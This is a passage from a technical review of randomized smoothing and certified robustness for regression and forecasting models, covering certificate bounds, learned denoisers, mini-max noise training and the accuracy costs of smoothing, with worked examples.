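| Mean, variance 16 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 29.3 |
| Mean, variance 16 and slope 1 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 29.3 |
| Median, normal outputs with standard deviation 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The slope helps only with small perturbations. At d = 2, nearly all of the bound comes from the second term. The median does better there only because its certificate uses the full distribution of outputs, which has no heavy tails in this example.

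If the outputs also have a known range, the defender can combine it with the mean, variance and slope to get a tighter bound. This bound has no closed formula, so Zhang and Frank reduce the search for the worst base model to functions of a single variable and solve the reduced problem numerically.

They tested this version on a model that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Over 100 images, the average certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.090 without the slope and 0.120 for α-smoothing. Each method used the noise level that gave it the largest average radius. At a radius of 0.15, 95% of the predictions were both certified and within 10 degrees of the truth, compared with 39% for α-smoothing.

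They also certified an existing model that estimates a person's age from a photograph, without retraining it. With a tolerance of 6 years, the average radius was 2.15, compared with 1.65 without the slope and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of the 100 images. A radius of 2.15 is nearly three times the noise level of 0.75, which is possible only if the outputs barely vary between noisy copies. Heavy noise can cause this by hiding the face, so the radius alone does not show that the predictions are still useful.

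Another weakness of the comparison is that Zhang and Frank set a "success probability" of 0.9 for all methods, but the term means different things for different methods. For α-smoothing it is the probability of an acceptable output, while for their own method it is the statistical confidence in the certificate. Their main experiments also omit Chiang and colleagues' median bound, even though α-smoothing did best with α = 0.49, which is nearly the median, in the age test and all the synthetic tests.

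Reliable confidence bounds are also harder to obtain for a variance than for a quantile. In the example with rare outputs of 100,000, a defender who draws 1,000 copies usually gets only zeros, estimates a variance of zero and certifies that the mean cannot move. Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that become accurate only as the number of samples grows, and they acknowledge that these give no strict guarantee for a finite sample. They consider the approximation accurate from about 10,000 samples, but their synthetic and age tests used 5,000.

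They checked the digit certificates with PGD at σ = 0.5. In 82 of the 100 cases, PGD found an attack within the distance searched, and on average this attack was 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. But in two cases the attack was shorter than the certified radius, which a valid certificate would have ruled out. They attribute both failures to sampling error.

### Bounds for a whole forecast

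A probabilistic forecaster needs a guarantee for its whole predicted distribution as well as its centre. Yoon and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how much an attack changes that distribution. For two distributions of a single number, this distance is the average gap between their matching quantiles. If an attack raises every quantile of tomorrow's demand by 3 units, the distance is 3.

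Their first theorem limits this distance per unit of perturbation, as the perturbation shrinks to zero. If G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r, and φ is the standard normal density, the limit is

(1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

The integrand comes from the same argument as the median bound. For a very small perturbation, the probability of falling below r can change by at most φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) · d/σ. Adding up these changes over all r gives the area between the old and new cumulative distributions, which is the Wasserstein distance.

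If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is s/σ. With s = 4 and σ = 1, a perturbation of length 0.01 moves the quantiles by at most about 0.04 on average. The theorem does not cover d = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues criticise the theorem for this restriction, but Yoon and colleagues also have a corollary for perturbations of any size. Under the corollary, the distance is at most a constant times d if extreme outputs are rare enough. The constant depends on σ and on how rare those outputs are, but the corollary does not give its value. For the version of smoothing that adds noise to new readings, a similar result limits the change in the forecast to a constant times the gap between the new reading and the model's earlier forecast of it.

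Chiang and colleagues' argument gives more usable limits because it applies to any quantile and still holds when the base model's outputs are random. With d = 0.5 and σ = 1, the 90% quantile under attack must lie between the 78.3% and 96.3% quantiles of the clean forecast. A shopkeeper who orders enough umbrellas to meet the 90% quantile could use these limits to calculate how much an attack might change the order.

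These limits are wide for the strongest attacks in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. With σ = 0.5 and a budget of 1.4, the median could move anywhere between the 0.3% and 99.7% quantiles. Establishing even these limits with 99% confidence takes about 2,070 sample paths, and the team drew 100. The theorems also assume the same noise distribution on clean and attacked inputs, but in these experiments the noise scales with the readings, so an attack that changes the readings also changes the noise.

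Liu and colleagues bound the change in a forecast of several series at once. For m series, they prove that the probability of all of them staying below any given set of thresholds changes by at most

(√m / σ) · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation across all series and time steps. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the bound says nothing once ‖δ‖ reaches σ/√m. Their experiments used 10 series and a noise level of 0.1, so this happens at 0.032. With noise proportional to the readings, that is a 3.2% change to one reading, or 0.3% to each of 96. Their attacker could change every reading by at least 50%. Using that full allowance on a single series of 96 readings would make the bound about 155.

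The factor √m is unnecessary. A probability is a mean of values between 0 and 1, so the bound for means applies with R = 1 and gives 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1 for any number of series. At a perturbation of 0.032, this limits the change in probability to 0.13, whereas the bound of Liu and colleagues allows a change of 1. The sharper bound never exceeds 1, but for the attacks in their experiments it is so close to 1 that it also guarantees almost nothing.

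### What training changes

These theorems apply to any base model that meets their assumptions, whether it is a network trained on clean data, a network trained with noise, or a simple formula. But most of the computed bounds depend on how much the outputs vary between noisy copies of the input, and noise training penalises this variation.

For the linear model with two identical inputs, the noisy outputs are normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the median certificate for a perturbation of length d is σ‖w‖ · d/σ, or d‖w‖. The noise level cancels out, and the result is exactly the most an attacker can move the prediction. Smoothing the ordinary model gives it a certificate but doesn't make it more stable. Noise training reduces the certificate at d = 0.5 from 0.5, for the ordinary weights of 1 and 0, to 0.314.

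Noise training is not guaranteed to tighten the certificate for every input, because it reduces a mixture of error and variation averaged over the training data. But models trained only on clean data often have weak certificates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), a paper on image classification, notes that randomized smoothing usually requires changes to training even though its theorem applies to any model.

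Chiang and colleagues avoided retraining by using a denoiser to remove most of the noise from each noisy image before passing it to the detector. Without this step, the clean score fell from 32% to 9.5% and the certified score from 4.2% to 0.4%. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to the denoiser and detector together as the base model. A forecaster could filter each noisy copy of the series in the same way.

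Training with noise does not by itself provide any of these certificates, because the finished model makes a single prediction from the raw input. A neural network can predict well on almost every noisy copy of an input and still have a narrow spike in its output at one point. An attacker who finds that point can cause the full error, which averaging with nearby predictions would have reduced.

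## Can the smoothing be learned instead of fixed?

In the defences described so far, a person chose the filter or the noise in advance, apart from a few settings fitted to data. A developer can instead learn a denoiser that cleans the noisy copies, the distribution of the noise used in training, or the set of perturbations that the model should resist.

| What the developer learns | What training changes | What runs at inference |
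|---|---|---|
| A denoiser | The denoiser only | Many noisy copies, each passed through the denoiser and the unchanged base model, then a median or mean |
| The noise distribution | A noise network and the forecaster, in turn | The forecaster alone, on the raw input |
| The perturbation set | A generator of realistic changes, then usually the predictor | The predictor alone, or an average over generated changes |

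### A denoiser in front of a frozen model

Noise training helps only those who can retrain the model. Others can put a denoiser in front of it, as Chiang and colleagues did with their object detector. For image classifiers, *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trained a separate network as the denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model instead, which removed the need for that training. A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise from them, so it can also serve as a denoiser. The defender only has to pick the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ.

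A denoiser can reduce how far an attacker can move a forecast. Suppose a simple pedestrian predictor takes a person's last step and repeats it 12 times. Its final position is 13 times the latest observed position minus 12 times the one before. With a Euclidean budget of 10 centimetres for the whole path, an attacker can move that prediction by 0.1 × √(13² + 12²), or 1.77 metres. Averaging over noisy copies does not help, because the predictor is linear. But if a denoiser first replaces nine observed positions with the straight line that fits them best, the attacker can move the prediction by only 0.21 metres with the same budget.

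The straight-line denoiser does badly when people change speed. If someone walks half a metre per step for four steps and then stands still for four, the original predictor keeps them in place, while the denoised version puts them 3.4 metres further on. A denoiser trained on real paths could learn to remove jitter while preserving real stops.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, built this defence for models that predict pedestrians' paths. Their denoiser is a small network with four convolutional and two linear layers. In training, it receives paths with varying amounts of added noise and learns to predict that noise. At inference, it starts from the step that matches σ and removes the noise gradually. The trajectory models do not change.

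The team tested one rule-based model, Social-Force, and three neural ones on Trajnet++, a benchmark of people walking in crowds. Each model takes nine past positions and predicts the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. The smoothed prediction is the median over 100 noisy copies, which gave much narrower bounds than the mean. The certificate covers perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 10 centimetres. The table gives the final displacement error in metres.

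| Model | Original, clean | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

Smoothing raised the clean error by only 1% to 8%, but the guarantees are weak for such a small attack. An attack of 10 centimetres, spread evenly over nine positions, allows a shift of 3.3 centimetres in each, while the attackers in the vehicle studies could usually move every position by half a metre or more. The certified worst case is still 63% to 82% above the smoothed model's clean error. The region that EqMotion's certificate allows contains another pedestrian in 57% of the scenes, although the prediction collides with one in only 10.6%.

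These bounds also leave out sampling error. The code in the 2024 preprint takes the quantiles directly from the 100 outputs, and the algorithm in the 2025 supplement adds no margin either. At σ = 0.28, the upper bound should be the 63.9% quantile. To be 99.5% sure of covering it with 100 copies, a defender needs about the 77th smallest output instead of the 64th. For normally distributed outputs, that roughly doubles the upper bound's distance from the median. With 1,000 copies, the distance would grow by about 30%.

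The supplement compares the certificate with an attack on the undefended model. On part of the data, PGD with the same budget raised EqMotion's error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, while the certified worst case for the smoothed version was 1.87 metres. A stronger attack might raise the undefended model's error above 1.87. But the supplement does not give the smoothed model's average error under PGD, so the comparison does not show that smoothing made the predictions more accurate under attack.

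### How much does learning the denoiser add?

The denoiser made the certificates tighter. Bahari and colleagues measured each certificate by half the diagonal of the box that must contain the final predicted position. They compared smoothed versions of EqMotion with and without the denoiser at equal clean error. The denoiser cut the half-diagonal from 1.20 to 0.78 metres at a clean error of 1.2 metres, and from 0.80 to 0.57 metres at a clean error of 1.4 metres.

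However, these figures may not belong to the learned denoiser. The 2024 preprint reports exactly the same values, and identical results for the three neural models in the table above, but it used a Wiener filter, a classical method that weakens the parts of a signal where noise probably dominates. Two different denoisers are unlikely to agree to two decimals every time, so it is unclear which one produced the published figures. They cannot show that a learned denoiser gives a tighter certificate than a classical filter.

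In a direct test of noise removal, the learned denoiser had a small advantage when the noise was larger. It reduced noise of size 0.40 to 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the Wiener filter and 0.29 for a moving average. For noise of size 0.08, the learned denoiser did no better than the Wiener filter.

The team also tried the learned denoiser in a simulation where a robot moves through a crowd. Input noise raised the robot's collision rate from 13.1% to 21.0%, and denoising brought it down to 15.1%. This suggests that denoising can help when sensors are imperfect, but an attacker can choose perturbations that the denoiser fails to distinguish from real movement.

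The bounds depend on what the attacker can change and what the model returns. When the attacker could change all pedestrians' paths instead of one, the half-diagonal for EqMotion grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same clean error. A version of EqMotion that predicts 20 possible futures had a half-diagonal of 0.64 metres and a certified worst case of 1.38 metres. But those figures cover only the future with the smallest certified error, which nobody can identify until the pedestrian has moved, so a robot planning its route would have to consider all 20 boxes.

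### Denoised inputs are not clean inputs

A denoiser rarely recovers the original input exactly, so the base model still receives inputs from a different distribution than its training data, a problem called covariate shift. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for image classification in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*.

Their derivation is short. Write the noisy input as x + σu, where u is standard normal noise, and let û be the denoiser's estimate of u. Subtracting the estimated noise leaves

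x + σ(u − û)

The base model therefore receives the clean input plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. The team added noise to 3,000 small photographs and denoised them in a single step. The denoised photographs differed more from the originals as σ grew, both in pixel values and on a measure of visual similarity.

A denoiser that minimises squared error can't avoid some error, because its best output is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one. Suppose electricity demand is 60 units except for a one-hour peak of 100, and the noise makes it impossible to tell whether the peak came at six or seven. If both are equally likely, the denoiser returns 80 for each hour. A forecaster trained on sharp peaks has no two-hour plateau like this in its training data. Removing the noise in many small steps, as Bahari and colleagues do, may not solve the problem,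 since errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

One remedy is to train the denoiser for its effect on the base model. Salman and colleagues did this with a stability loss, which rewards the denoiser when the classifier's prediction on the denoised image matches its prediction on the clean one. For a regression model f and denoiser h, the equivalent would be to minimise

E[(f(h(x + e)) − f(x))²]

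In the electricity example, this would penalise the plateau only if the plateau changed the forecast. Training needs the gradient of f but does not change f. Because the target is the model's own clean prediction, the denoiser would learn to preserve that prediction even where it is wrong.

Hedayatnia and colleagues adapt the classifier instead. They draw random noise for a training image, adjust it in PGD-like steps to increase the classification error on the denoised image, and train the classifier on the result. They report the best certified accuracy to date on three image benchmarks. But this requires retraining the classifier, which the denoiser was supposed to make unnecessary.

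Bahari and colleagues kept their trajectory models fixed, so their results do not separate the error caused by unfamiliar denoised paths from the error caused by information that the noise destroyed. Retraining a model on denoised paths could reduce only the first kind of error.

### Learning the noise during training

Besides training with fixed noise, Liu and colleagues tested a "mini-max defence", in which a noise network learns to produce damaging perturbations while DeepVAR learns to forecast despite them. For each of the ten series, the noise network sets the mean and spread of a normally distributed perturbation and the probability of applying it. The team capped the sum of these probabilities at five, so if the network treats all ten series alike, each has at most a 50% chance of being disturbed.

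Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed. Add perturbations from the noise network to the training histories, and adjust the network so that the squared error of the forecasts grows.
2. Hold the noise network fixed. Draw new perturbations and adjust the forecaster so that it gives the true outcomes a higher probability.

The noise network has no role at inference, so the method adds no cost there, but it also provides no certificate.

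This method lies between noise training and adversarial training. Noise training draws perturbations from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model's weaknesses, while adversarial training searches for one damaging perturbation for each example. Here, the noise network learns which kinds of perturbation do the most damage, but the forecaster still trains on random draws. If the spread of the network's noise shrank to zero and it always disturbed the same series, each history would get one fixed perturbation, much as in adversarial training. If the noise kept a mean of zero and a constant spread, the method would reduce to noise training.

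The linear model with two identical inputs shows how learned noise differs from fixed noise. Suppose the noise on the two inputs is independent and has a total variance of 0.5. Fixed noise splits the variance evenly, which adds 0.25 to the expected squared error when the weights are 1 and 0. Learned noise can put all the variance on the first input, which adds 0.5. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both kinds add 0.125. Learned noise therefore penalises reliance on one input more heavily, which pushes training more strongly towards spreading the weight.

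The next table gives the weighted quantile loss on clean data and with nine altered series. "Fixed noise" means training with noise, then averaging at inference.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Fixed noise | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, last two hours, PGD | 0.228 / 0.464 | 0.153 / 0.424 | 0.184 / 0.197 |
| Traffic, last two hours, probabilistic | 0.228 / 0.408 | 0.153 / 0.338 | 0.184 / 0.191 |
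| Traffic, first hour, PGD | 0.273 / 0.648 | 0.269 / 0.517 | 0.245 / 0.382 |
| Electricity, PGD | 0.285 / 0.828 | 0.218 / 0.833 | 0.215 / 0.750 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 0.291 / 1.032 | 0.224 / 0.892 | 0.234 / 0.647 |
| Taxi, PGD | 1.214 / 2.561 | 1.257 / 2.542 | 1.045 / 2.237 |
| Taxi, probabilistic | 1.212 / 2.482 | 1.224 / 2.240 | 1.048 / 1.492 |
| Wiki, PGD | 0.165 / 0.628 | 0.080 / 0.445 | 0.233 / 0.219 |
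| Wiki, probabilistic | 0.175 / 0.846 | 0.083 / 0.275 | 0.238 / 0.291 |

With nine altered series, the mini-max defence had the lowest loss in eight of the nine rows. The best result was on Traffic, where PGD raised the defended model's loss by only 7% but doubled the undefended model's loss. The probabilistic attack uses the same kind of noise network as the defence, so the rows for that attack test the forecaster against noise close to what it was trained on. PGD finds perturbations differently, which makes the Traffic result more impressive.

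The mini-max defence is less effective against weaker attacks. When the probabilistic attack altered three series on Electricity, the loss was 0.808 with the mini-max defence, 0.725 with no defence and 0.458 with fixed noise. On Wiki, the mini-max defence's loss on clean data was nearly three times that of fixed noise.

Every PGD attack on Wiki unexpectedly lowered the mini-max loss below its clean value. One possible reason is that the forecaster trained only on histories from the noise network. If each of ten series has a 50% chance of disturbance, only one history in 1,024 is entirely clean. The forecaster may therefore fit disturbed data better than clean data. Adding clean histories to the training data could reduce this problem. PGD may also have failed to find damaging perturbations.

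On Electricity, whether the mini-max defence helps depends on the measure of error. When PGD altered nine series, the defence reduced the quantile loss from 0.828 to 0.750. But it raised the average relative error of the mean forecast from 101% to 125%, and it also raised this error when PGD altered three, five or seven series. The two training steps use different losses, which may explain the mixed results. The forecaster can make the true outcomes more probable by predicting a wider distribution, without moving its mean closer to them. The error bars are also large, at about ±0.4 on both quantile losses. This defence might help a shopkeeper who orders by the 90% quantile but hurt one who orders by the mean.

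### Learning which changes to resist

Most of these defences assume a simple limit on the size of the attacker's changes. Such a limit allows many changes that would never occur and excludes some large but realistic ones, such as a meter that reads 5% too high all day. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, instead learn the set of allowed changes from examples. They train a generator on pairs of original and altered images, such as the same scene under different lighting. The generator takes an image and a short numerical code, and returns an altered image. The allowed changes are those it can produce from codes below a chosen magnitude.

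A developer can then search the codes for damaging changes and train the model on the results. Alternatively, the developer can add random noise to the code rather than the pixels and average the predictions, which gives a certificate for changes within the learned set.

Wong and Kolter worked with images, so their results don't show how well this would work for regression. In principle the median certificate still applies, because it holds for any function of the code, including a generator followed by a forecaster. An electricity company could train the generator on pairs of raw meter readings and later corrections. But the certificate would cover only changes that the generator can produce, and an attack may look nothing like ordinary meter faults. Zhang, Hu and colleagues went partway towards learning the perturbations from data by taking driving limits from recorded traffic.

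### Forecasters that users cannot retrain

Users normally run large pretrained forecasters as they are, which rules out the mini-max defence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues showed that attackers can steer these models' forecasts towards a reversed trend, a steady drift or a scaled-up version of the original, as well as increase their errors. The team suggests that sparse architectures and pretraining on several tasks may improve robustness, but only a model's developer can make those changes.

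A user can put a denoiser in front of the forecaster. If the forecaster's parameters are public, the user can train the denoiser with the stability loss. If a company provides only the forecaster's predictions, the user can still train the denoiser to reconstruct clean series, though this training does not account for which errors most affect the forecasts.

Long histories make a certificate harder to obtain. If an attacker can change each of 256 readings by 1 unit, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 16. The median certificate then needs σ = 16 to keep the bounds at the 15.9% and 84.1% quantiles, so the noise on each reading is 16 times as large as the attack on it. A denoiser has to remove most of that noise without removing the daily pattern. Long histories make this easier because the pattern appears many times.

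A denoiser has the same difficulty as a symmetric filter at the end of the series, which remains the weak point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the most recent readings tend to be the most vulnerable, and by default their attacker can alter only those.

The extra computation could also be a problem. For EqMotion, smoothing with 100 copies increased the prediction time only from 0.07 to 0.1 seconds, because a graphics card can process the copies together. A much larger forecaster may already use most of the card's capacity, so smoothing could slow it more. A provider that charges per forecast could charge 100 times as much for 100 copies.

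The adaptive wavelet filter that Shi and colleagues tested needs only one forecast but provides no certificate. Its results with rare events were weak, so learned denoisers will probably struggle with them too. A denoiser trained mostly on ordinary days may treat a real surge in demand as noise and make it much smaller in the history the forecaster receives.

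## Why does smoothing cost accuracy on untouched inputs?

Smoothing replaces the model's answer at one input with a summary of its answers at nearby inputs, and those answers may be wrong for the original input. A small shift in a classifier's scores can leave the predicted class unchanged, but any shift in a regression model's output changes its error. *FS-IQA* (2025), a paper on models that score image quality, describes certified defences as fundamentally harder to develop for continuous outputs than for discrete ones.

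Random noise can raise the clean error in four ways, and noise training repairs only some of the damage. (The lag of an input filter is a separate problem.)

| Source of error | Effect of noise training | What can help at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging flattens curves | Usually flattens them further | Less noise, or the median where the response only rises or only falls |
| Noisy inputs are unfamiliar | Repairs part of the damage | Noise that resembles real variation, or a denoiser |
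| Forecast distributions widen | Reduces the part caused by the noise | Combining quantiles instead of samples |
| Distinct outcomes blend into one | No direct repair | Median, trimming, or a separate average for each outcome |

### Averaging flattens curves

Near an input x, a smooth model's output on a noisy copy is roughly f(x) + f′(x)e + ½f″(x)e². The noise e averages to zero and its square averages to σ², so

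g(x) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) · f″(x)

With several inputs, the sum of the second derivatives replaces f″. Averaging leaves straight stretches unchanged, lowers peaks and raises troughs. It multiplies the height of a response sin(kx) by exp(−k²σ²/2), so the response keeps 61% of its height when kσ = 1. The standard deviation of the noise is then only about a sixth of the response's period.

Sharp bends cause the same problem. Suppose cooling adds nothing to electricity demand below 18°C and 50 megawatts for every degree above it. With σ = 2 degrees, the smoothed model predicts about 40 megawatts of cooling at exactly 18°C, because the warmer copies raise the average and the cooler ones can't go below zero to offset them. The median avoids this error because half of the copies are at or below 18°C and return zero. The median is unbiased whenever the prediction only rises or only falls with a single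 input. At a peak, the prediction falls on both sides, so the median is also too low. For f(x) = −x², it is 0.455σ² too low at the peak, compared with σ² for the mean.

The error from smoothing depends on the model's curvature summed over all its inputs, so it can grow with the length of the history. For example, a model that responds most strongly to one pattern p in the history might have output exp(−‖x − p‖²/(2w²)), where w sets how closely the history must match. If σ is a fifth of w, smoothing keeps 98% of the peak output when the history has one reading, but only 15% when it has 96. The median does no better with 96 readings, because nearly all the noisy copies lie at about the same distance from p.

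Researchers first described this effect for classifiers. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proved that if all the inputs assigned to a class fit inside a ball, smoothing shrinks that region and eventually removes it. For two classes and a ball of radius 1, the region disappeared at σ = 0.651 with three input dimensions and at σ = 0.141 with 50. The effect is milder in the regression example, where the peak gets lower but does not disappear.

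Training with noise does not usually correct this bias. When kσ = 1 and the clean inputs are spread evenly, a flexible model trained with noise learns a wave with 61% of the true height, and averaging at inference reduces this to 37% of the true height. Averaging 20 noisy predictions before computing each training loss could restore the height to 92% of its true value, but it would also restore the steepest slope to 92%.

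### Noisy inputs are unfamiliar

A model trained on clean data can also fail on noisy copies because its training data contained nothing like them. Hedayatnia and colleagues give this as the reason smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly in practice. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an image classifier trained without noise, using σ = 0.12, the median accuracy over ten classes of small photographs fell from 91% to 15%. With the same level of noise added during training, accuracy was 67% even for the worst class.

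Training with noise did not fully fix the problem at higher noise levels. At σ = 1, a noise-trained classifier recognised 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. Mohapatra and colleagues explain that noise training enlarges the regions of compact classes, which only partly offsets the shrinking. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image narrowed the gap between classes slightly, but using 50 widened it.

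A similar pattern appears in regression. In the roundabout tests by Schumann and colleagues, adding position noise increased ADAPT's error on clean inputs. Training on the same noise removed about a third of that increase when the noise was 25 centimetres and 62% when it was 1 metre. For Trajectron++, training on the noise removed only 18% of the increase at 25 centimetres, and at 1 metre it made the clean error larger.

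Training cannot restore information that the noise has hidden from the model. Suppose an extra factory shift raises electricity demand by 20 units for one hour, and the right forecast for the next day is 140 after an extra shift and 100 otherwise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 and both kinds of day are equally common, even the best guess at the kind of day from one noisy reading is wrong 31% of the time. The defender still has the raw reading, but each run of the model receives only one noisy copy. A model that picks the likelier kind of day therefore forecasts about 128 on average after an extra shift, instead of 140.

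The median of these forecasts is still 140, because 69% of the copies lead to the right guess. A longer event is easier to recognise because the model can combine the readings. If the extra demand lasts 16 hours, only 2.3% of the model's guesses are wrong. Smoothing therefore tends to preserve repeated patterns better than brief events.

### Forecast distributions widen

Yoon and colleagues define the smoothed forecast as an average of the distributions that the base model predicts from the noisy histories. The variance of such a mixture has two parts:

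total variance = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

If each forecast has a standard deviation of 3 and the noise spreads their means with a standard deviation of 4, the mixture has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. Its centre can stay the same, so the wider spread can leave a measure that scores only point forecasts, such as normalised deviation, unchanged.

Suppose the base model is right about the uncertainty and all the distributions are normal. Its 90% interval extends 4.9 units either side of the centre, while the smoothed model's extends 8.2 units and contains the outcome 99.4% of the time. A shopkeeper who orders by the 90% quantile would order 6.4 umbrellas more than the expected number instead of 3.8, and the expected quantile loss at that level would rise by 25%.

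Widening the interval helps if the base model was overconfident. If the true standard deviation is 5, the original interval contains the outcome only 68% of the time, and smoothing restores the nominal 90%. Widening can also help under attack. In the first case, an attack that moves both centres by 4 units cuts the narrow interval's coverage to 62%, while the wide interval still covers 92%. But the extra width reflects how the model responds to artificial noise, so it isn't guaranteed to match either the real uncertainty or the possible damage from an attack.

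Noise training can narrow the mixture by making the means less sensitive to noise. If it reduces their spread from 4 to 2 without changing the width of the individual forecasts, the total standard deviation falls from 5 to 3.6. But the individual forecasts may become wider, because a noisy history contains less information about the future.

A defender can also avoid the widening at inference by summarising quantiles instead of pooling samples. The base model gives one 90% quantile for each noisy history, and the defender can return the median of these quantiles. In the example this median is 3.8 units above the centre, as before, and the median certificate of Chiang and colleagues applies to it directly. The drawback is the extra computation, since a forecaster that estimates each quantile from 100 sample paths would need 10,000 paths for 100 noisy histories.

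### Distinct outcomes blend into one

Some inputs are consistent with two very different outcomes. Suppose a car at a junction will end up either 4 metres to the left or 4 metres to the right, and the model predicts left for some noisy copies of the input and right for others. The table shows the combined prediction from 100 copies, with negative numbers for left. The trimmed mean discards the lowest 35% and the highest 35% of the predictions.

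| Copies predicting left | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −1.6 m | −4.0 m | −4 m |
| 60 | −0.8 m | −2.7 m | −4 m |
| 51 | −0.1 m | −0.3 m | −4 m |
| 49 | +0.1 m | +0.3 m | +4 m |

The mean describes a path that no driver would take. Trimming recovers a real path only when the minority is small enough to discard. The median always picks a real path here, but it jumps by 8 metres when two copies change sides, so a small attack can reverse it. Its certified range therefore includes both outcomes for an attack of length 0.5σ when 60 copies predict left.

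In two dimensions, even the median can produce a path that matches none of the copies' predictions. Suppose a third of the predictions place the car 10 metres to the left and 2 metres ahead, a third place it 12 metres straight ahead, and a third place it 10 metres to the right and 3 metres ahead. Taking the median of each coordinate separately places the car 3 metres straight ahead, in the middle of the junction.

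Models that return several possible paths can still have this problem. Schumann and colleagues average sets of sampled paths, and if the samples are independent, the first path may turn left in one set and right in another. With 20 copies and a 60:40 split, the averaged paths cluster around 0.8 metres to the left with a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres, and almost none reaches either real outcome. Averaging the error over all the sampled paths would not reveal this. In this example, the average error stays the same, and the mean squared error falls because a prediction in the middle is never wrong by the full 8 metres.

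Bahari and colleagues usually avoid mixing different manoeuvres by combining only the prediction closest to the true path from each noisy copy of the input. A deployed system cannot do this because it does not know the true path in advance.

A more practical method is to sort the predictions by manoeuvre and average within each group, giving a left path with a probability of 60% and a right path with 40%. A planner could then prepare for both paths. The defender can certify these probabilities, since each one is the mean of zeros and ones. Under an attack of length 0.5σ, the probability of a left turn stays between 40% and 77%. The method requires a reliable way to group the paths. If noise affects the grouping, each average may still contain paths from different manoeuvres.

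Training with noise doesn't solve this problem. When the input doesn't settle which of two outcomes will happen, a model that minimises squared error predicts a position between them, even without noise. Noise can make such ambiguous inputs more common by hiding the small change in heading that distinguishes a left turn from a right one.

### When noise lowers the clean error

Smoothing sometimes improves accuracy on untouched inputs. On Electricity, where Yoon and colleagues used a noise level of only 0.1, averaging at inference lowered the clean error for the first forecast hour from 0.071 to 0.066, a statistically significant improvement. Noise training often lowered clean error too, as did control noise for ADAPT at the roundabouts.

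A trained model contains errors of its own, and averaging can remove them. Suppose the true outcome is sin x, but the model has learned sin x + 0.1 sin 20x because it fitted accidents in its training data. Smoothing removes the false ripple and flattens the true wave:

| σ | Mean squared error on clean data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.0069 |
| 1 | 0.0774 |

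A little noise helps because the false ripple varies faster than the true wave. If the ripple were part of the true outcome, the same smoothing would erase real detail.

Noise in training acts as the penalty on steep slopes that Bishop derived, which discourages the model from learning such ripples. This penalty is also linked to robustness. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) cites a 1997 result that regularised least squares has the same solution as a robust optimisation problem that minimises the worst error over a set of possible data. Restraining a model's weights can therefore both improve predictions on new data and limit the damage from an attack.

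If this account is right, noise should help most when the model overfits and data are scarce, and other regularisation could bring the same gain. Yoon and colleagues trained every model for 50 epochs and left most settings at their defaults, so better tuning might have given the plain model the same clean accuracy.

### Choosing the noise level

The effect of the noise level σ depends on its size relative to the input distance over which the model's response curves. This distance differs between inputs, so a single σ for both temperature and demand could be negligible for one and far too large for the other. It also changes with the units. Converting demand from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies the readings by 1,000, so σ must grow by the same factor to have the same effect.

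The proportional noise in Yoon and colleagues' attack experiments adjusts to a change of units from megawatts to kilowatts. Its curvature bias is proportional to the square of the reading, so the bias is usually largest when demand is highest. Near zero there is almost no bias but also almost no smoothing. This suits solar output, which really is zero at night, but suits temperature badly. Ten per cent noise on a reading of 20°C is 2 degrees, but it is 29 degrees if the same temperature is recorded in kelvin. A reading of 0°C gets no noise. In their experiment with a single manipulated reading, Yoon and colleagues instead divided each series by one scale factor before adding noise, so that readings of zero received noise too.

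The right noise level (σ) also depends on the model. Bahari and colleagues varied σ for three pedestrian predictors on the same data. To certify the final position to within 0.72 metres, they needed σ = 0.32 for AutoBot, 0.28 for EqMotion and 0.16 for D-Pool.

Zhang and Frank chose σ by the average certified radius, which does not measure how far the smoothed prediction is from the truth. For f(x) = x², smoothing with σ = 0.5 raises every prediction by 0.25, and this shift does not affect the average certified radius. In their digit test, heavy noise happened to reduce accuracy only slightly. Among predictions certified to a radius of 0.05, the average error was 4.4 degrees at σ = 0.75, compared with 3.6 degrees for α-smoothing at σ = 0.12, although the two averages may cover different images.

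Mohapatra and colleagues show how selective reporting can hide the loss of accuracy. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3, the average certified radius of correctly classified images grew from 0.34 to 1.80. When they counted misclassified images as having a radius of zero, the average peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.32.

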